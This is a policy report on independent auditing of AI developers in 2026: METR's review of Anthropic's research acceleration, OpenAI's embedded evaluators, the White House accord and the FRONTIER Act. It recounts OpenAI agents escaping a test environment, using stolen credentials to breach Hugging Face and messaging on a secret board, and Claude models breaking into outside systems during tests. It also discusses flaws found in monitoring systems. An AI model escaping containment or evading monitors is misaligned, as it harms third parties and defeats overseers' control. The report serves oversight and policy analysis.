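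METR's verdict on the July models came 16 weeks after the date it covered. By then Anthropic had finished training two newer models, which it called Model 3 and Model 4 in its dealings with METR, so the review was already out of date as a judgement on the company's latest systems when it was published. METR partly made up for this with a companion study that measured the speed of progress in October.

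For that study, METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's data, and it interviewed around 15 key staff. One test used an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so this test could not settle whether Anthropic's speed-up was above or below a factor of two.

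METR then looked for the cause and ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It concluded that most of the acceleration in October probably came from AI's help with research, and Rodriguez gives METR's best guess as about 80 per cent. Staff who used the strongest internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for an older model a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figures came from informal polls and interviews, a weak kind of evidence that METR had criticised in May, and this time METR warned that they were hard to interpret. For example, the twelvefold gain that staff estimated is much larger than the twofold gain in measured progress.

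The evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a true factor of 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which are easier to measure than open-ended research, and real progress may be slower. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further gains within a year, but its view on this changed several times as more data arrived. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the official wording. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as reading her colleagues' report to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

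### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the supporting evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it.

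In a few cases Anthropic also withheld relevant information from METR that it considered too sensitive to share, and the interviews left out some topics by agreement. The two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with METR also collected data, carried out analysis and commented on the work. Their help was valuable because METR thought they knew more than anyone else at the company about how to measure the acceleration. But it also meant that the audited company's own experts helped produce the evidence, as a finance department does in a financial audit.

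Anthropic's reason for the redactions is stronger than most companies' reasons for secrecy. A plant in Gujarat that hid its chimney readings protected only itself, whereas if METR had explained exactly how Anthropic doubled its pace, other developers could have copied the method and brought on the danger that METR was assessing. But the same details are commercially valuable, and an outsider who can't see them can't tell how much of the secrecy is for safety and how much is for business.

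### What Anthropic did afterwards

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, wrote on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them as commercially necessary and as a way to avoid giving other developers "a roadmap". He said this work had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace.

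Five days later the company changed its official position. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic had written in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and announced in an amendment of 10 November that it had met it. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The day before the amendment, it had published the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document that accompanies a release. There Anthropic did not consider the model itself to have met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

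METR's report may have contributed to the change, but Anthropic had already warned investors that the change could come soon, and it did not cite METR's findings as its reason. Anthropic still released Mythos 5.2 and another model, Fable 5.2, on 9 November, four days after METR published its report.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced that training of its next model would start in January instead of November, while the company improved its security and alignment work. He also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research into more capable ones. The training delay was not a response to the published review. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the prospectus of 26 October, ten days before METR's publication, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month to improve protection against theft.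 METR was still working inside the company in October, so its evaluators may have influenced the decision in conversation, but the public record does not show this.

Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin. The objection is fair, though the author concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The embedded METR team might be able to confirm the delay and the 14-day wait from internal records. A report on either would be a good early test of the new arrangement, because the claims are specific and Anthropic benefits if people believe them.

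METR's clearest documented effect on Anthropic came earlier, before METR had published anything on the subject. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts how Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. Power's more hopeful argument about auditing applies here, since having to account to an outsider made the company look again.

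### A public disagreement that readers cannot check

METR's November reviews are hard to reconcile with the claim that evaluators chosen by developers only lend them legitimacy. Anthropic had told the public that its speed-up was below two. METR replied that this figure was too low and that the company might already have crossed its own threshold. News coverage expressed alarm rather than reassurance. Anthropic's co-founder publicly agreed with much of METR's report, whereas X replaced an auditor that had criticised it.

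METR's finding that Anthropic's research is speeding up undermines the company's safety case, but it may please investors, and Anthropic began trading on the stock exchange two weeks after METR published. The episode therefore shows that METR will contradict Anthropic, but not how Anthropic would react to a finding that hurt both its reputation and its share price. A better test would be a conclusion by METR that a model Anthropic was about to release was too dangerous.

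Readers must also take much of the disagreement on trust. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than METR considers ideal. The redaction right left METR's verdict intact but removed most of the means of checking it. Anyone can see the benchmark trend, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can examine most of the reasoning behind the estimate that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. If METR misread the data, for instance by missing a bottleneck, there is no second evaluator with the same access to point it out.

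Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. He wants Congress to see the full version and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion of a subpoena. Officials could then check METR's reasoning against the evidence without revealing that evidence to Anthropic's competitors, if they had staff who could understand it.

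## OpenAI's outside assessors

Anthropic brought METR in gradually, starting with a review of a practice report. OpenAI let outsiders look closely at the company after an accident in July 2026. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company through which developers share AI models.

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and outside tests of GPT-5 for autonomy, deception and other dangers. Those testers had examined models, but the breach raised questions about the company itself, such as how it had contained its agents and what its staff had noticed.

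### Six days on site

Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated the breach with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They published their findings in late August, at the same time as OpenAI's own technical report. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. According to the magazine Mother Jones, OpenAI at first gave them two days, then invited them back twice.

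Three people cannot read that much in six days. Even if all three were there throughout, each would have had to read almost 3,900 messages a day on top of any other work. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt later added that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and left out key details.

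The work resembled an accident investigation more than an audit, because the researchers were reconstructing what had happened, not checking OpenAI against a standard. But it had the main strength of a good audit, because people outside the company examined its records and published a conclusion. Readers could also compare their report with OpenAI's. That comparison is limited because both teams depended on records that OpenAI held, so both accounts could miss an event that OpenAI's systems had failed to record.

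Calling the result a whitewash would be unreasonable. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) called the findings shocking and treated them as a warning about attacks on banks and hospitals. Greenblatt and his colleagues also admitted their weakest point, the reliance on AI agents, without pressure from a regulator. But readers can't tell from the admission which findings a person had checked.

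METR and Redwood were testing another arrangement with OpenAI at the same time, though the public did not hear about it until 22 October. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to assess the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI gave the researchers access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. It also had someone accompany them on site and issued them devices that never left the building.

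OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers of the summary do not know whether anything is missing. METR and Redwood did report finding vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting the safeguards it actually uses, but they noted that they had not verified the repairs. The Bangladesh Accord handled repairs better by publishing reported and verified ones side by side.

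### Altman's pledge

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to follow Anthropic in letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with "employee-like access" to its internal systems. He did not define the phrase, but outsiders can test the promise because people who have worked at OpenAI know what an employee can open, read and ask.

Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may do damage inside the company before its release, and the danger may depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo Research concluded that outside evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's.

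### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators.

Korbak and Balesni both link their dismissals to their dealings with outside evaluators. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports Korbak's account that a manager blamed the way he had communicated with METR. He says nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets,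 which he denies.

Neither man believes this was the real reason. Korbak thinks OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni thinks the company punished all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, cited in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

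OpenAI rejects all of this. In a statement of 9 October, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They claimed that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the company never fires people for raising concerns. They also agreed with the letter's call to preserve model monitoring, and promised to announce contracts with outside assessors within weeks.

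Both sides agree that the researchers' contact with outsiders was at issue, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule and whether the rule was the real reason for the firings. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes that report and adds OpenAI's claim that the misconduct went further.

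Outsiders cannot settle this. Someone can sincerely support audits and still mishandle secrets, and a company that employs thousands of people with access to valuable information has to enforce its policies. OpenAI says it gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. That explains its silence towards the public, but not why it also gave Korbak no details, if his account is right.

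For auditing, the effect on the remaining staff may matter more than who is right. Evaluators learn much from employees, who know which tests the team skipped and which dashboards go unread. Wang warned that staff who work closely with outside safety groups could be next "without being told why". An employee who has read about the dismissals and doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which conversations with outsiders are safe and will probably have fewer of them. In their September open letter, the evaluators asked companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but that condition doesn't cover the employees who talk to them.

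Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. It did not, and in November it named METR as one of its assessors, although on narrower terms than METR had wanted.

### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

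Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Transluce will judge OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which are meant to reveal deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will analyse models during training to find and fix faults.

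The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and press coverage of OpenAI's own post. The publication rows for METR are based on OpenAI's general description of the programme. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through training.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
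|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with six staff | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Does OpenAI approve the assessor's staff? | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, not defined further |
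| Who may be interviewed | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Unclear | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Unclear |
| Payment | Unclear | None, under METR's general policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| Redactions | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Unclear |
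| What the assessor may publish | Two reports; information from staff only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Its findings, after redaction | Results on released models only | What it learns as the work goes on |

"Unclear" appears most often for METR and Goodfire. Mother Jones complains that OpenAI left METR's "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" undefined, and found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of all. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI for copyright violations, but anyone can check this complaint against the announcement.

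There is only a preliminary agreement for the second METR assessment. It would test the monitoring system again, presumably under better publication terms, since METR and Redwood said after the summer exercise that they expected more transparency in future.

### Measured against the forum's conditions

Of the five minimum conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, OpenAI's agreements do best on the number of evaluators and worst on access.

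OpenAI has brought in four organisations with different skills, which is more than many expected. But their work overlaps little, so if METR misses something in the training run, no other organisation has the task of finding it. Apollo Research and METR will both examine whether OpenAI would notice a misbehaving model. All four work on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and none has the task of judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI describes this arrangement as only the first phase.

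OpenAI's assessors vary in how independent they are. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI and keeps editorial control, and METR refuses payment from AI companies in general. But OpenAI can reject individual Transluce staff for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest reasons. A company has good reason to vet people who will handle its secrets, though it could also use this power to turn away a known critic.

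Goodfire fits the condition least well. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has described its own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, and the company intends to publish some of it. But the work is closer to consulting than to an audit, and counting Goodfire among four independent assessors gives it more standing than its task justifies.

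Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which goes beyond the narrow redactions that the forum's transparency condition permits. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, and Transluce mentions no time limit. Apollo Research has a better safeguard, since OpenAI agreed not to seek redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce fully meets another part of the condition, since it can take concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

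Nobody has reported that OpenAI has promised not to sue or drop its assessors in retaliation for a bad report. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's cooperation for the second assessment.

Of the forum's conditions, the one on access is closest to Altman's pledge, and the agreements do not meet it. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. In that proposal, METR wrote that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

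METR is the best case for comparing OpenAI and Anthropic, because it works with both. At Anthropic its embedded evaluators have employee-like access, while at OpenAI it will study one training run. METR's skill and independence are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what each developer was willing to offer. Anthropic's terms aren't always the better ones, since SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review, whereas Transluce can publish its report on OpenAI's released models without OpenAI's approval, subject to redactions.

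### Approved colleagues and no Slack

Critics focused on whom the assessors may talk to. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio, quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She thought only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and pointed out that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging tool. She thinks employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

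Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI draws up a list of employees who may speak to the team. If anyone else approaches an assessor, the assessor must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. For example, an engineer who wasn't on the list and had noticed that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend could tell Apollo only after OpenAI knew she wanted to talk. If an approved employee mentioned it, Apollo still couldn't publish it unless OpenAI formally attested to it or the team could establish it from other evidence.

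Both rules have advantages. After the October dismissals, an employee on the list at least knows that the conversation is allowed. Requiring confirmation protects the report from gossip and misremembered details that assessors could not sort out in a few months on site. The monitoring logs might also prove the engineer's story without anyone's testimony. But an engineer with something awkward to report risks the most by asking permission.

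OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about what they learn informally. It also agreed that Apollo Research may say publicly when OpenAI declines to attest to something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

Korbak thinks OpenAI has broken its promise. He says embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and he calls Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to withdraw quietly. He lost his job at OpenAI weeks earlier, so he isn't neutral, but Transluce's own description of its access supports him.

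Mowshowitz is more divided. He welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's willingness to do this without being forced to. But he notes that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in late September, and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. He takes this as a sign that the company is backing away from that promise, which it has not kept, and measuring itself by a vaguer commitment that it has plausibly met.

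Mother Jones goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on much of what the assessors examine. That is right, but the same criticism applies to any arrangement that a company can refuse, including Anthropic's. Only a law can take the final say away from the company. The magazine also objects that OpenAI gave each assessor different terms, which is a weaker objection on its own. OpenAI replies that access depends on what each evaluation needs, and someone judging a set of tests doesn't need the same files as someone studying a training run. Different terms do make it harder to know what the title "embedded assessor" means, since it covers both six weeks with selected documents and four months with a team of six.

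### OpenAI's reply that no standards exist

OpenAI's general answer to NPR was that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations. Its spokeswoman, Gaby Raila, said the company expected to deepen these relationships and help establish best practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, argued that the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking relevant safety claims.

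Raila's statement is true in the sense that no regulator or standards body has settled how embedded evaluators should work. But the forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier, and Transluce will use the forum's AEF-1 standard to document the conditions it worked under. OpenAI also didn't need an industry standard to know what Altman had promised, and Anthropic had put a version of employee-like access into practice a month before.

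Ahmad's argument is stronger. A team that spends six weeks judging alignment evaluations may learn more from raw transcripts than from company-wide access, and few assessors could make good use of everything an employee can see. The summer's investigators already had more material than they could read. The argument fails only if the important evidence lies outside the agreed area, and only OpenAI, which set the limits of that area, knows what it excludes.

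Apollo Research has avoided overselling its position. It titled its announcement a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, and called the work a first step to broader rights, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It will test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
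- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These are specific claims of the kind Apollo Research had recommended in September. They are also broad denials, while its access covers only agreed models and periods. It could disprove the third claim with a single example. If it finds none, it will have supported the claim only for the models and months it was allowed to examine, and readers will need to apply that limit to any announcement OpenAI makes.

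### Disclosing the limits of an audit

Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it considers essential and calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will report which access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Both can tell readers whether redactions matter. METR and Redwood had no such right in the summer exercise, so the terms have improved within a few months.

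Reporting these refusals largely clears the assessors of audit-washing, because an assessor who writes that the company refused to hand over records is not claiming more credibility than the evidence justifies. It can also put pressure on the company, since each refusal will appear in a public report. And it let critics respond at once, as Von Arx and Mowshowitz could not have objected to the restrictions if nobody had described them.

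OpenAI announced "deep access", but Transluce described less access than an employee has. Someone who reads only the headline will think the access was deeper than Transluce described. Even with disclosure, readers have to find the assessor's own account and compare the two. Journalists did this in November, but investors and customers may not do it each time a report appears.

Some limits can't be fixed by disclosing them, however attentive the reader. Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models, which are the ones that the public cannot test for itself. Imagine two outcomes of its pilot:

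- It finds little deception in the released models and little in the internal one.
- It finds little deception in the released models and a great deal in the internal one.

In both cases the public report would contain the same reassuring results and the same notice that the agreement forbids publishing the rest. Transluce could add that the restriction had affected its conclusions, but under the terms it has described, it couldn't publish the results that would explain why. Readers who know about the limit know not to apply the results to unreleased models, but they still can't learn whether there is anything to worry about. That matters more for a frontier developer than for a factory because AI models can cause harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing inside the company.

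OpenAI's answer to this problem is that the board committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This is better than reporting only to the managers whose work is being assessed, and a director who ignored a written warning would find it hard to claim ignorance later. But the terms Transluce describes do not require the committee to act on the findings or tell the public about them.

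Disclosure protects readers from reading too much into an assessment, but only if they read the disclosure. For the internal-only models, it shifts all responsibility for judgement from the public to a few directors. Transluce seems to accept this, since it writes that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency and oversight.

The agreements have not yet visibly displaced anything. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The lawsuit must have been in preparation before the agreements became public, so it is weak evidence about their effect. How legislators and judges respond when OpenAI cites its assessors next year will be a better test.

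None of the four organisations appears to have published a report under the new agreements. Transluce's report cannot come before mid-January 2027, when its six weeks end, and Apollo Research gave no starting date for its four months. The most informative parts of Transluce's report may be its list of declined requests and what it writes about the models it could not discuss. If the report is harsh, the follow-up planned for early 2027 will show whether OpenAI still grants the broader access that it and Transluce have discussed.

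## The White House accord and the plans to license AI auditors

When OpenAI announced its outside assessors in November, it presented them as support for a White House accord that six companies had signed seven weeks earlier. The accord covers outside auditors in one clause and is not backed by law. Legislators in California and in Congress are working on plans to license auditors, under which a government would decide who may audit an AI developer and could withdraw that permission.

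### What the six companies signed

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the one-page text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promises to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". An independent committee of the company's board is to receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

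The phrase "as intended" makes the company's own intentions the standard. An auditor could confirm that a monitoring system catches everything its designers meant it to catch without considering what they forgot, which is close to checking procedural compliance. Under the quoted wording, the auditor's reports go to the board committee, with no promise to publish them.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to set standards. CNBC (2026) lists as open questions who will fund the auditors, what access they will get and whom they will report to. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore both cite the same clause while giving METR very different access.

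Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that never hired an auditor would break its commitment, but no agency is responsible for enforcing the accord. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, still wrote the next day that the companies' commitment "should give people more confidence" in the technology, although no auditor had yet reported under the accord.

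### Did the accord hold off regulation?

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a post on an online forum, argues that evaluations of AI make sense only alongside regulations that do not exist, and that "they crowd out effort at passing such regulations". It criticizes Apollo Research's published plan, which assumes that regulations will require outside audits and some action when the results are worrying.

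The events around the accord seem to fit the concern about audit-washing. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump commended the executives for "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC. In June he had ordered a scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. A briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction.

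The accord gave the administration an argument against strict rules, which it had opposed long before any company promised an audit. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that an executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The June scheme was voluntary too.

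Congress was also slow before the accord, so the accord can't explain that earlier delay. On 17 September, twelve days before the signing, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared a House committee over the summer and none had reached the floor. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had written much of the package, called the process "frustratingly slow".

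Since the signing, pressure for binding rules has grown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, now the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, is drafting "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill" and wants a separate bill on emergency shutdowns passed before January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, taking at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for a compulsory framework but warns that divided government makes any law uncertain.

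In California, Governor Gavin Newsom treated the federal government's trust in companies to police themselves as a reason to act. None of these politicians is known to have dropped a bill because the companies had promised audits. The accord itself says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The companies have not openly used voluntary audits to argue against compulsory ones. CNBC reports that Anthropic backed two California bills on AI auditors in August and that OpenAI endorsed them in September, on the day Newsom signed them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told a sponsor of the main federal bill that the company supported the bill's provision on outside verifiers.

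Still, these laws rely mainly on audits. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said at the conference Saxena covered that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing, so this part could move quickly. Congress might pass these measures and leave firmer limits for later, much as Britain's Modern Slavery Act ended up with a disclosure clause in place of stricter duties. Auditing would then have displaced stricter rules, but this has not happened yet.

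### Fathom's market for verifiers

The plan behind most of the bills comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that Andrew Freedman co-founded and runs. Fathom says philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes three steps. The government sets outcome-based safety standards, which specify results but not methods. It then licenses private expert bodies, called independent verification organisations, which compete to check whether AI systems meet the standards. Companies that opt in receive a signal that customers can trust and "legal clarity".

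In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar scheme in which private regulators, unlike Fathom's verifiers, could penalize the developers they oversaw.

"Legal clarity" can mean protection from some lawsuits, and the extent of that protection differs between versions. In an article excerpted in the California State Senate's *In The News*, the policy analyst Dean Ball suggested that AI companies could most easily unite behind a federal standard that shielded them from most liability. Such broad protection would make a verifier's certificate very valuable to developers, which would give them a strong reason to choose a lenient verifier.

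In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) base their case on last summer's hacking incidents. They argue that the public learned of the incidents mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have found them otherwise. Hugging Face had also noticed suspicious activity on its own servers. They add that Boeing does not decide alone whether its planes may fly. They expect a licensed market to draw engineers and auditors out of the AI companies and to give insurers a basis for pricing catastrophic risks.

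### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the federal version on 23 July, with drafting help from Fathom. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sets up two different audits.

| | Compliance audit | Assessment by a licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
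| What it covers | Whether the developer followed its own safety framework | Whether the framework, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable |
| How often | Yearly | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Who hires the auditor | The developer | The developer, from a list of licensed bodies |
| Who sees the full report | The developer; officials may ask for a redacted copy | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time |

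The first audit assesses procedural compliance and the second assesses substantive adequacy. Few of the auditing schemes that critics complain about have tried to measure both. The developer may pay its compliance auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. It treats the developer's safeguards as acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. The bill gives no formula, but the plainest reading is:

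*anticipated benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion. If the verifier accepts a forecast of $300 billion in benefits, the model passes. If it accepts only $90 billion, the same model fails. The limit on risk therefore depends on a forecast that the developer has an incentive to inflate, whereas a Gujarat boiler had to stay under 150 milligrams however much cloth the factory sold.

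The verifier has considerable powers on paper. A developer that refuses it access faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The verifier must report any limits on its work and correct an earlier finding within seven days of deciding it no longer holds. The public gets a redacted report, but federal officials and participating state attorneys general can have a redaction reviewed if they think it is too broad. METR had no such review when Anthropic removed most of its evidence.

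The bill is weaker on what happens after a bad report. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier then gives its opinion of the response. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the model's development or use. In other cases, the bill leaves any required fixes to later rules. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but asked for more tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

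The Commerce Department can revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But the bill protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could not do so against a verifier that followed the rules. After the Karachi fire, the victims' lawyers complained that certifiers faced almost no legal risk, and the bill would write similar protection into law. This protection is understandable, since a small nonprofit could not survive a lawsuit over a disaster, but it leaves the threat of losing the licence as the main deterrent.

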